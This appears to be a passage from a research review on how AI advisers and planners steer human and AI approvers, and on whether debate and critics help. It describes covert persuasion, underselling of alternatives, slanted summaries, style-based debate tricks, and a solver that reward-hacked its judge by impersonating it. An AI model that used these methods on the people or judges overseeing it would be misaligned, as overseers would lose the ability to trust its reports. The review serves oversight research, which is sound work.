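The persuaders in MindGames openly favoured a proposal. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advisers that concealed their aim, in a randomised trial with 233 participants. Participants rated four options for a purchase or an emotional problem, talked with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. One option was best for the person described in the scenario, and the other three were harmful in different ways.

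For example, a participant shopping for a fitness tracker could choose one that met the stated needs and budget. The alternatives were a suspiciously cheap product available only for pre-order, an over-budget one with unnecessary features, and one with a low initial price and a costly subscription. All the options were invented, so participants could not rely on a familiar brand.

All the advisers ran on GPT-4o. The researchers told one to give neutral help. They gave two others a points system that awarded 100 points for getting the participant to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the best option. They also told both of these advisers to reason about the participant's beliefs and vulnerabilities, and gave one of them a list of established manipulation tactics, such as charm, diversion and false urgency.

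| Outcome after the conversation | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

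The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% with the neutral adviser and 62.3% with an adviser that had a hidden aim. The table's figures are more likely to be right, because they make the four possible outcomes in each group add up to 100%.

Participants had written descriptions of all four options throughout, so the advisers could not steer them by leaving one out. The advisers could only change how participants weighed the options or add claims of their own. The adviser with the list of tactics invented information in about 4% of its messages about purchases. It more often diverted attention from a problem or made an option sound pleasant.

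Giving the adviser a list of manipulation tactics made no clear difference to how many people switched. Instructions may still matter, because the adviser without the list also knew each participant's personality scores and had been told to consider their weaknesses. But a developer who checks a planner's instructions for named manipulation tactics could find none in a planner that steers people as strongly as one given such a list.

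Few participants objected to the adviser. After purchases, 87% of participants whose adviser had only a hidden aim called it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. When the adviser also had the list of tactics, 29% mentioned such signs, so the tactics may have made its motive easier to notice. For emotional problems, 8% mentioned such signs without the list and 10% with it. The researchers did not ask directly about hidden motives, so more people may have had suspicions they did not mention.

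Even with the neutral adviser, participants switched to a harmful purchase in 28% of cases, perhaps because GPT-4o was itself biased or because they were unsure which product was best. Either way, the difference of about 33 percentage points between the first two advisers is a better measure of steering than the 61% alone.

A much larger study by Akbulut and colleagues supports the finding about tactics. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided money between two investment funds or compared two food supplements. One version of the model had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had the covert goal without those instructions, and was told not to deceive or invent facts.

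In the policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the first version's messages and 8.8% of the second's, but the two versions changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally. The extra instructions did affect some outcomes in the other topics. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion, while making people doubt their surroundings and disparaging other groups correlated with more. These exploratory correlations suggest that counting manipulative phrases in a plan would be a poor way to estimate how much the plan will influence its readers.

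The comparison group in this study is unusually relevant to plan approval because its members, instead of talking to a model, read six cards that favoured one option, much as a council might read a slanted report. Talking to the model influenced investment decisions much more than reading the cards did, and policy opinions somewhat more. For supplements, the version of the model with only a covert goal strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. The supplement cards were presented as focus group reviews, which may have made them especially convincing, and participants found the model repetitive when it discussed health.

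A planner that answers questions is sometimes more persuasive than its written report. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on one population may not predict how approvers elsewhere will respond.

### Underselling the alternatives

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment that was closer to an ordinary choice among many options. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to each person and secretly marked them as sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

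When search results listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of participants chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. A chatbot that also listed sponsored books first, but kept the original descriptions, raised this only to 26.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one. What the model wrote about the books had a large effect, while the conversation and the order of the books had little effect by themselves. Results did not differ significantly among the five models.

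This experiment also allows a rough comparison with a neutral description. The chatbot with the original descriptions presented similar options through the same interface, so the difference of 34 percentage points comes mainly from the instruction to persuade and the resulting language. The publishers' descriptions were not exactly neutral, but the publishers had no reason to favour the books that the researchers later picked at random.

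Models told to promote books almost always praised the sponsored ones more warmly. They also added caveats to the others and described them briefly and flatly, so they wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues found that caveats about the alternatives were the strongest predictor of readers choosing a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions of the alternatives. The models rarely made outright false claims. Because they chose their tactics in response to each reader, the analysis cannot prove that underselling the alternatives caused the choices, but underselling is more consistent with the size of the effect than praise is.

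A planner that describes all the options could do the same to the mains repair. It might write two lively pages about the wells and one dull paragraph about the mains, with a warning about roadworks. The repair would still be listed, every figure could be correct, and a councillor checking the document for exaggerated claims about the wells might find none.

Only 22% of participants who talked to the openly promotional chatbot reported any bias. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, 15% reported bias, and 40.7% still chose a sponsored book. The model apparently became less conspicuous by tailoring fewer recommendations to the reader and describing the unsponsored books more fully. A planner that had to avoid suspicion might also have to give up some influence, though the chatbot kept a good deal of it in this experiment.

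A warning before the task and a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book lowered the share of sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the change was not statistically significant. Readers could tell from the label which books the chatbot was promoting, but not which of its caveats to ignore. Telling a council that the planner favours the wells might be equally unhelpful, because the councillors would still have only the planner's account of the mains.

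It is less clear that the readers lost anything. Afterwards, they could keep their book or take $1 instead, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by only about five percentage points in the groups with a promotional chatbot. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse on average than the rest. A planner that promoted plans because they were weak, or because they were profitable for its owner, could do more damage with the same influence.

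### Summaries that change the emphasis

All the models discussed so far had instructions to persuade. A planner might shift people's choices without that aim, just by condensing a long document. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes research, presented in December 2025, on language models' summaries of product reviews. The summaries changed the sentiment of the original in 26.5% of cases, for example from negative to positive, and omitted qualifications that came later in the text.

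The researchers then showed 70 people either original reviews or summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Participants who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers had picked examples where the summary changed the framing drastically, so these figures do not estimate the effect of a typical summary. The models were small or old, and newer ones may preserve the original emphasis better. But the result shows that a shortened document can mislead readers even when nobody has asked for persuasion.

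A council usually reads a summary before deciding whether to open the full proposal. If the proposal mentions arsenic on page 90, an honest but careless summarizer could leave that out as easily as a manipulative one.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 278 people on Amazon's AI summaries of reviews. Both the summaries and the reviews changed people's opinions of a product, and negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. Participants said they preferred reviews by other customers and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. Asking councillors whether a summary influenced them would therefore be an unreliable check. The stronger effect of negative summaries fits the book experiment, where caveats about other books predicted choices better than any favourable statement about the sponsored ones.

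Bad sources can make the problem much worse. *The Illusion of Choice* tested an AI system that retrieves documents to help people make a decision with a known right answer. The researchers planted misleading documents and also told the system to reframe the evidence it found. Together, these changes reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points. Because the two changes were combined, this result doesn't show how much reframing would reduce accuracy if the documents were accurate.

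Only 40% of people corrected their initial decision after receiving new evidence. After the researchers disclosed the possibility of manipulation, only 60% of those who had used the manipulated system recognised it, and 30% of those who had used an unmanipulated system wrongly thought it was manipulated. If half of all systems were manipulated, about one accusation in three would be wrong. At these rates, a council that rejected every report it found suspicious would reject 30% of the honest reports and approve 40% of the slanted ones.

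### Experts, higher stakes and other voices

The participants in these experiments were mostly online volunteers who were paid a few dollars to choose books, gadgets or policies. A council spending £40 million would study its options for much longer and could hire an engineer. That should help against an AI adviser that hides a subscription fee, but the AI planner would also have more time to prepare, and the facts would be harder to check. None of the experiments varied the stakes enough to show which of these differences matters more. Participants also decided alone, whereas a sceptical councillor can warn the others.

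Professional knowledge may not protect an approver who tests a plan by arguing with the AI system that wrote it. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged an AI system's analysis, it often argued harder instead of reconsidering, adding appeals to credibility, logic and emotion even when the analysis was wrong. A councillor who asks whether the wells will run dry could get a more persuasive defence of the wells instead of a better estimate.

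In most of the experiments, the model was instructed to persuade people, which limits what the results can predict about ordinary planners. They measure how strongly a model can steer people when it tries, and a planner trained only to write accurate plans might not try. The experiments also do not measure how likely training on approvals is to make a planner steer people in the same ways.

These experiments also included no rival to answer what the persuader said about the alternatives. In MindGames, nobody argued for the third proposal, and in the book experiment a single chatbot described both the sponsored books and their competitors. A rival planner could write its own account of the mains repair and, in the example with nine facts, disclose the two that the wells planner left out. That might not be enough to change people's minds, since most of o3's success with human targets came from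 something other than selecting facts.

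## Experiments in which critics or opponents help human judges

Two experiments published in 2026 tested how people judge debates between AI systems, and their results seem to conflict. In one, reading a debate made people more accurate. In the other, debaters won more verdicts by changing their style, whether or not they were right.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research but lost interest after concluding that such flights were not viable.

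Participants first chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Others took part in a consultancy, where they questioned a single copy that argued for either the true or the false statement. Everyone then answered again. The instructions forbade looking anything up, so participants could not check the facts a debater cited.

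Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 corrected a wrong answer and 4 abandoned a right one. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 corrected a wrong answer and 18 abandoned a right one. A single persuasive AI system therefore changed more minds than a debate did, but did not improve accuracy. It also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate.

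The gain of 16 percentage points probably overstates how much debate helps. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve, and the difference between their final scores is small enough to be due to chance. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and then discussed it, and both improved less.

| Procedure | Right at first | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
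|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Across the three debate groups, which had 324 people in total, debate raised accuracy from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight people corrected a wrong answer, and 25 abandoned a right one. Afterwards, 134 people were wrong, compared with about 162 if everyone had guessed at random.

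People who began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, had the most to learn. Their accuracy in the main debate group rose from 20% to 44%, still worse than a coin toss. A councillor convinced that groundwater is always clean may likewise need more than a short exchange about arsenic.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges of debates about COVID-19 reached a higher final accuracy, 70.1%. According to Carro and colleagues, those judges knew more at the start and improved less.

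A debate about one claim may also help people judge related claims. Another 89 participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about American policy, for example, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question, but this was not significantly better than guessing.

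### Several judges

A council decides as a group, and groups did somewhat better than individuals. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The latter was the highest final accuracy of any procedure with human judges, though 25 of the 72 groups were still wrong.

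Most of that improvement came from the debate, and voting added a few points. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 63% of the time, which is close to what happened. Seven such people would be right 68% of the time.

Larger groups help less when their members share a false belief. With weighted voting, groups were right after the debate 86% of the time if most members had started with the true general belief, and 44% of the time if most had started with the false one. If nearly all the councillors believe the town has to find a new source of water, adding councillors who agree will not help the case for repairing the mains.

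Discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Some participants talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after giving their verdicts on a debate. Their accuracy barely changed, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Others exchanged messages with two AI models that took opposite sides, and the small improvement in their accuracy could easily be due to chance. The participants were strangers without relevant expertise, and a council that includes an engineer might gain more from talking. It could still ask members to write down their verdicts first, to see whether the discussion brought new facts or only made them more confident.

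In this experiment, more confident judges were right more often. Of the people who judged a debate alone or before discussing it with others, 61% were right. Among the 28% whose confidence was at least 85, 75% were right. A council that acted only on such confident verdicts would make fewer mistakes but leave most questions undecided.

### When one debater changes its style

In Carro and colleagues' debates, both sides used the same model and nearly the same instructions, so neither had much advantage in presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave one side an advantage.

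The experiment used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had believed guilty. Each side presented the facts that suited it, made its argument and replied to the other. The debaters could interpret the evidence differently but were told not to invent any. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without seeing the original story, and decided who was guilty. Participants earned an extra 50 cents for a correct verdict.

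In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's argument and reply in a style expected to exploit a known bias. They did this equally often for the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect.

| Style | What the debater did | Shift towards that side, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Organised its later arguments around the facts in its opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
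| Fallacies | Repeatedly used one kind of faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used legal, forensic or technical terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Used many more words and added a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four combined | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

No single style had a statistically significant effect, as only about 75 people saw each, but the combined effect was significant. The side that spoke first won 67% of verdicts when the researchers had rewritten its own turns, and 50% when they had rewritten its opponent's. The estimate of 8.6 points is half of that difference. Style may not explain all of it, because the longer arguments also contained an additional reason.

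In the debates without any rewriting, the first speaker won 71% of verdicts. Compared with that baseline, rewriting in a new style had no visible benefit for the first speaker but helped the second a great deal. However, only 72 people read the baseline debates, so this imbalance may be due to chance.

The styles helped both right and wrong accusations, so they did not change overall accuracy. Participants identified the culprit about 51% of the time with or without rewriting, no better than guessing between two suspects. The researchers did not ask for a verdict before the debate, so the results cannot show whether reading it helped.

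Two features of the design may make the effect larger than it would be in practice. Liu and colleagues showed each rewritten debate to six AI judges and regenerated it unless it moved at least one judge towards the rewritten side and none away. They also left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation by pointing out a false dilemma or putting the jargon into plain English, as a live opponent could have done. In other ways the experiment may understate the danger, since the researchers did not adapt the styles to individual readers and no AI system had practised on people.

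Participants were poor at noticing the manipulation. When asked afterwards, 55% of those who had read a rewritten debate reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an untouched one. Only 30% could identify the rewritten side. These people had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, but they answered after giving their verdict, so some may have called the side they had rejected biased. Participants were no better at identifying which bias had been used, and those who knew about that bias chose the rewritten side as often as anyone else.

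The most confident participants were right less than half the time, and people were slightly more likely to side with the rewritten argument when they were more confident. Weighting votes by confidence, which worked well for Carro and colleagues, might therefore give slanted arguments more influence.

Of the people who read a rewritten debate and explained their verdicts, eight pointed to an inconsistency. Only two of those eight sided with the rewritten argument, compared with 63% of the others. All eight had judged the easiest story, in which a mother says her missing son left his lunch at home, although it is in his school locker. Looking for inconsistencies also doesn't help when a report misleads without contradicting itself, such as one that gives the true cost of the wells but omits the arsenic.

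Relying on physical evidence did not have the same effect. People who did so were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else who gave reasons, partly because they were mostly judging the easier stories. But they still sided with the rewritten argument 69% of the time. Relying on physical evidence may help people reach the right answer without making them less sensitive to a debater's presentation.

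The order of speakers may matter more than style. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the order never varied within a story, and two stories used each order, so the difference might come from the stories. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for AI judges, an advantage for the second speaker. A council can guard against either effect by giving half its members the two reports in reverse order.

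### How debate can help and still reward style

Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate between evenly matched sides, while Liu and colleagues compared verdicts on debates in which different sides had the better presentation. A debate can bring people closer to the truth on average and still favour the side that writes more persuasively.

As a rough calculation, suppose the 8.6-point shift also applied to the 324 people who judged debates about science. If only the side defending the false statement used a persuasive style, accuracy after the debate would be about 50% instead of 58.6%, which would erase nearly all the improvement from 48.5% before the debate. If only the side defending the true statement used it, accuracy would be about 67%, and if both sides did, the effects might cancel out.

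The danger to a council therefore depends on which planners put the most effort into presentation. If the planner with the weakest scheme has the most to gain from a polished report, an opponent that argues plainly may not be enough to protect the council. The council could require both planners to use the same format and length, but this would remove only some of the advantage.

The questions also differed in how much relevant knowledge judges already had. Someone reading about supersonic flight may remember Concorde when a debater mentions it, so a true argument can draw on what they already know. The detective stories were fiction, and participants knew only what the two debaters chose to tell them. A council reading about an aquifer nobody else has tested is closer to the position of those participants, although it can pay for a test.

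### Hidden texts and missing facts

Earlier experiments found larger benefits, mostly when the debaters had a text the judge could not read. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked people to judge arguments about science fiction stories they had not read, while the debaters could reveal short verified quotations. With skilled human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, but there was no clear difference when GPT-4 took those roles. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the stories but used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the human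 judges with AI models on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text the judge lacked.

A planner with private borehole data has this kind of advantage over a council, so the hidden stories are a reasonable test of selective detail. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts after a consultancy with a human expert, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This kind of mistake did not occur in debates, where the opponent could quote the missing passage.

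In debate, by contrast, the honest debater had failed to use an important argument or piece of evidence in 46% of the wrong verdicts. The formal models require an opponent to have the same facts and be able to prove them, but this finding implies that it must also recognise which ones matter.

Judges also contributed to their own mistakes. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts after debates, the judge had decided after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first, and another whenever a judge has just switched sides. A council could easily adopt this rule, so that if the wells planner's reply changes a councillor's mind, the mains planner can answer it before the vote.

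Searching for more persuasive arguments can help a judge when an opponent is present. Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that an AI model predicted would be most persuasive. This made AI judges less accurate in consultancies but more accurate in debates, because the debater with the right answer had real passages to quote and gained more from the selection than its opponent did. The experiment doesn't show whether human judges would also benefit from a search aimed at their own weaknesses, and the detective stories are a reason for caution.

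### Critics and second opinions

In the simplest kind of review by a critic, the approver asks an AI assistant about the plan and decides how much to trust the answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reports that people who talked to an unreliable assistant answered difficult questions better than the assistant alone or people without help.

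Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those results in *Confirmation bias* and were less optimistic. On factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the benefit may have come from people using their own answers when they knew the subject and otherwise accepting the assistant's. That works when people know things the assistant does not, so it would not help a council whose planner knows more than it does about every part of the scheme.

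Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI model was usually but not always right. It was right on three of the four questions each person received. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, and everyone could then question the model freely.

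On average, participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading both arguments made people more cautious, and they moved less towards the model's answer. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong.

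A second opinion may therefore protect the approver from a planner's bad recommendations, but it can also make the approver cautious enough to reject good ones. A council would gain most from a second opinion when the planner has a strong interest in one option, and least when the planner is nearly always right.

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people look online for evidence about long answers by GPT-4. Participants became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. GPT-4 also advised some of them on how to check its claims, but this gave them no overall advantage. People who have already seen a planner's conclusion may mostly look for evidence that supports it. A councillor could avoid some of this by listing what a good water scheme needs before reading any proposal.

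The review of scientific papers is the closest comparison for documents as long as a real plan. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. In their written comments, they identified a specific weakness of the AI reviews 260 times and a specific strength 132 times. The count of weaknesses includes only problems the scientists thought worth mentioning, so it doesn't measure how often an AI reviewer was wrong.

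As in the formal model of the wells, false alarms can make a critic useless even if it finds many real faults, so someone has to check what it reports.

A trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, included such a check. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a second AI model looked for problems in the AI-written reviews, and people then inspected every review it flagged. Because the second model did not see the papers, it could detect a review that made little sense but could not check whether a fault described in the review was really in the paper. A council that wants to catch invented faults would have to give its checker the plan and the underlying data as well as the criticism.

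Better tools can help people find faults without an AI critic. *ExCritique* (2026) presents a visual interface for examining large numbers of AI-written explanations. In a short, timed task, participants found more problematic explanations with it than with a simpler tool. A similar display could show the costs, risks and assumptions of several plans side by side, which might make gaps easier to spot.

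### Testing a critic of presentation

On this evidence, a council should expect an opponent to help most when it can quote facts from documents both sides hold. It should expect much less help in resisting the influence of wording, emphasis and length, because nobody in the detective debates challenged these and readers seldom noticed them on their own. Even when the debaters were evenly matched, about two in five judges were wrong.

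All of these experiments either asked people a question with a right answer or asked reviewers to find substantive faults. A critic that looks only for false claims would find nothing wrong with a plan that is accurate but slanted. A critic of presentation would restate the wells' nineteen good summers out of twenty as one summer of shortage, ask for the missing water tests, and point out that nobody has costed the mains repair.

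None of the debaters or assistants described here was trained to do this. *Tampered ML* (2026) suggests how researchers could measure it. It takes an experiment design from a published paper, inserts one realistic flaw and tests whether an AI model detects it. Human reviewers first choose the sounder of the original and altered designs, then learn what the flaw is and judge whether it is real and important.

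To test critics on plans, researchers would start from a neutral description and slant it in one way, by changing the wording, leaving out a decisive fact or dropping an alternative. One group would read the neutral description, a second the slanted one, and two more the slanted one with a critic's comments, either on its facts or on its presentation. A critic works if people who read its comments choose the same plans as people who read the neutral description. Reliably detecting a difference of 8.6 points would require roughly 500 people per group.

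A fifth group should read the neutral description with the critic's comments, because a critic that criticizes every plan could lead people to reject good ones. The researchers should also let the planner revise its report after seeing how the critic works, because a planner that adapts can undo much of a critic's benefit.

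## Experiments that train or test AI systems before AI judges

A planner can revise its report after seeing how approvers respond, and training does much the same over many thousands of attempts. Researchers have trained AI systems to win approval on tasks with known answers, to find out whether such training makes the systems better at the tasks or only more convincing. People cannot read so many attempts, so AI models usually act as the judges.

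### Training on human ratings

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the only one of these training experiments that tested the trained systems on people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

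For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and one that imitated general ratings of chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest available tests, because people who check code tend to write a few simple tests.

Then 35 people judged answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. They approved more of the AI's work from after training than from before, although the later work was hardly more likely to be correct.

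| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

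The evaluators in the first row ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between two answers. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, so they had not become careless. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented or selectively quoted evidence was more believable. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

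Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these models, which nobody had told to mislead anyone.

Later work has cast doubt on the size of these effects. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions were never given the passage. The software also cut the passages given to the model in training so short that 86–88% of questions could not be answered from the remaining text. Because the model usually could not find the right answer and was not rewarded for having it, it could learn little except persuasion.

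Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with full passages and a newer model that they allowed to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy no longer fell during training, but it barely rose above chance. They reran only the version with general chatbot ratings and did not repeat the tests on people. In the programming task, only about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, so its results may be less distorted.

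In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defended leaving passages out of the reward model's input as realistic, because people with limited time cannot check long documents either. This is a weak defence of a paper that presented its method as standard practice and did not mention the cuts. But it describes a town council fairly well, since councillors who vote on the wells without seeing the borehole data are in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the relevant passage. An AI planner trained on their votes would learn more about how to sound right than about water. Whoever scores plans for training should therefore have the data on which the plans are based.

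### Training a solver alone and with a critic

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, shows more clearly what happens during training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces human raters. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed throughout training. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, which imitates people supervising a system more capable than they are.

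In the simplest version, the solver wrote a solution and the judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the fraction of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, a critic read the solution and wrote a reply, and the judge considered both. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. One model played both roles and learned from both. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

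The researchers measured judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.69. If the solver then learns to write so persuasively that the judge accepts 24 of the wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.14, even though 69% of the verdicts are still right.

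When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. When it trained with a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A solver rewarded for true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

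The two-point gain is modest and comes from comparing three runs without a critic to four runs with one. The stability matters more, because someone training a system without an answer key sees only the reward. The reward keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall, so they cannot tell when to stop.

The tricks the solver learned on its own were crude. It inserted comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training nearly all of its solutions contained them. It also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the same period and became more superficial. A human councillor would notice a water plan that contained a fake approval, but a planner trained on councillors' votes would learn tricks that work on them.

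Two other remedies failed. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, which the researchers had hoped would make it harder to fool. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that assessed solutions one at a time, because the comparing judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Open agencies could have the same problem, since their approvers compare plans all the time. The second remedy required the solver to set out its work in short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because keeping to the format took effort away from the mathematics.

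In early trials, training with a critic that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than training with no critic. This fits the formal model in which the planner adapts to its critic. A council that buys a critic and never updates it may therefore lose the critic's protection as AI planners improve.

Selecting answers for a judge's approval can have the same effect as training for it. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, generated up to 20 answers to each of ten programming questions and kept the one that did best with the judge. Without a critic, this raised the share of answers the judge accepted but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed the effect. The experiment was tiny, but it closely resembles a planner writing many drafts and submitting the most persuasive one.

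Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had already reported a similar contrast in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Training models to win debates made judges four percentage points more accurate, while training a single adviser to convince the judge brought no such improvement.

### Limits on the critic

DeepMind's critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its replies grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers began penalising critics that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, though the critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits kept training stable.

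A critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error to a judge that needs the explanation. The limits also did not eliminate bad style. With 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate. The DeepMind team's blog post about the work describes a critic that wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable" flaw.

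The critic's standard instructions, to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that mattered, did not keep it honest. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right. By the end, it rarely did, and it behaved like a critic instructed to attack, because both received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

An honest critic would also have had trouble convincing the judge. In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to train critics. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do it well, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. A critic may therefore learn to recognize a bad plan long before it learns to convince a judge.

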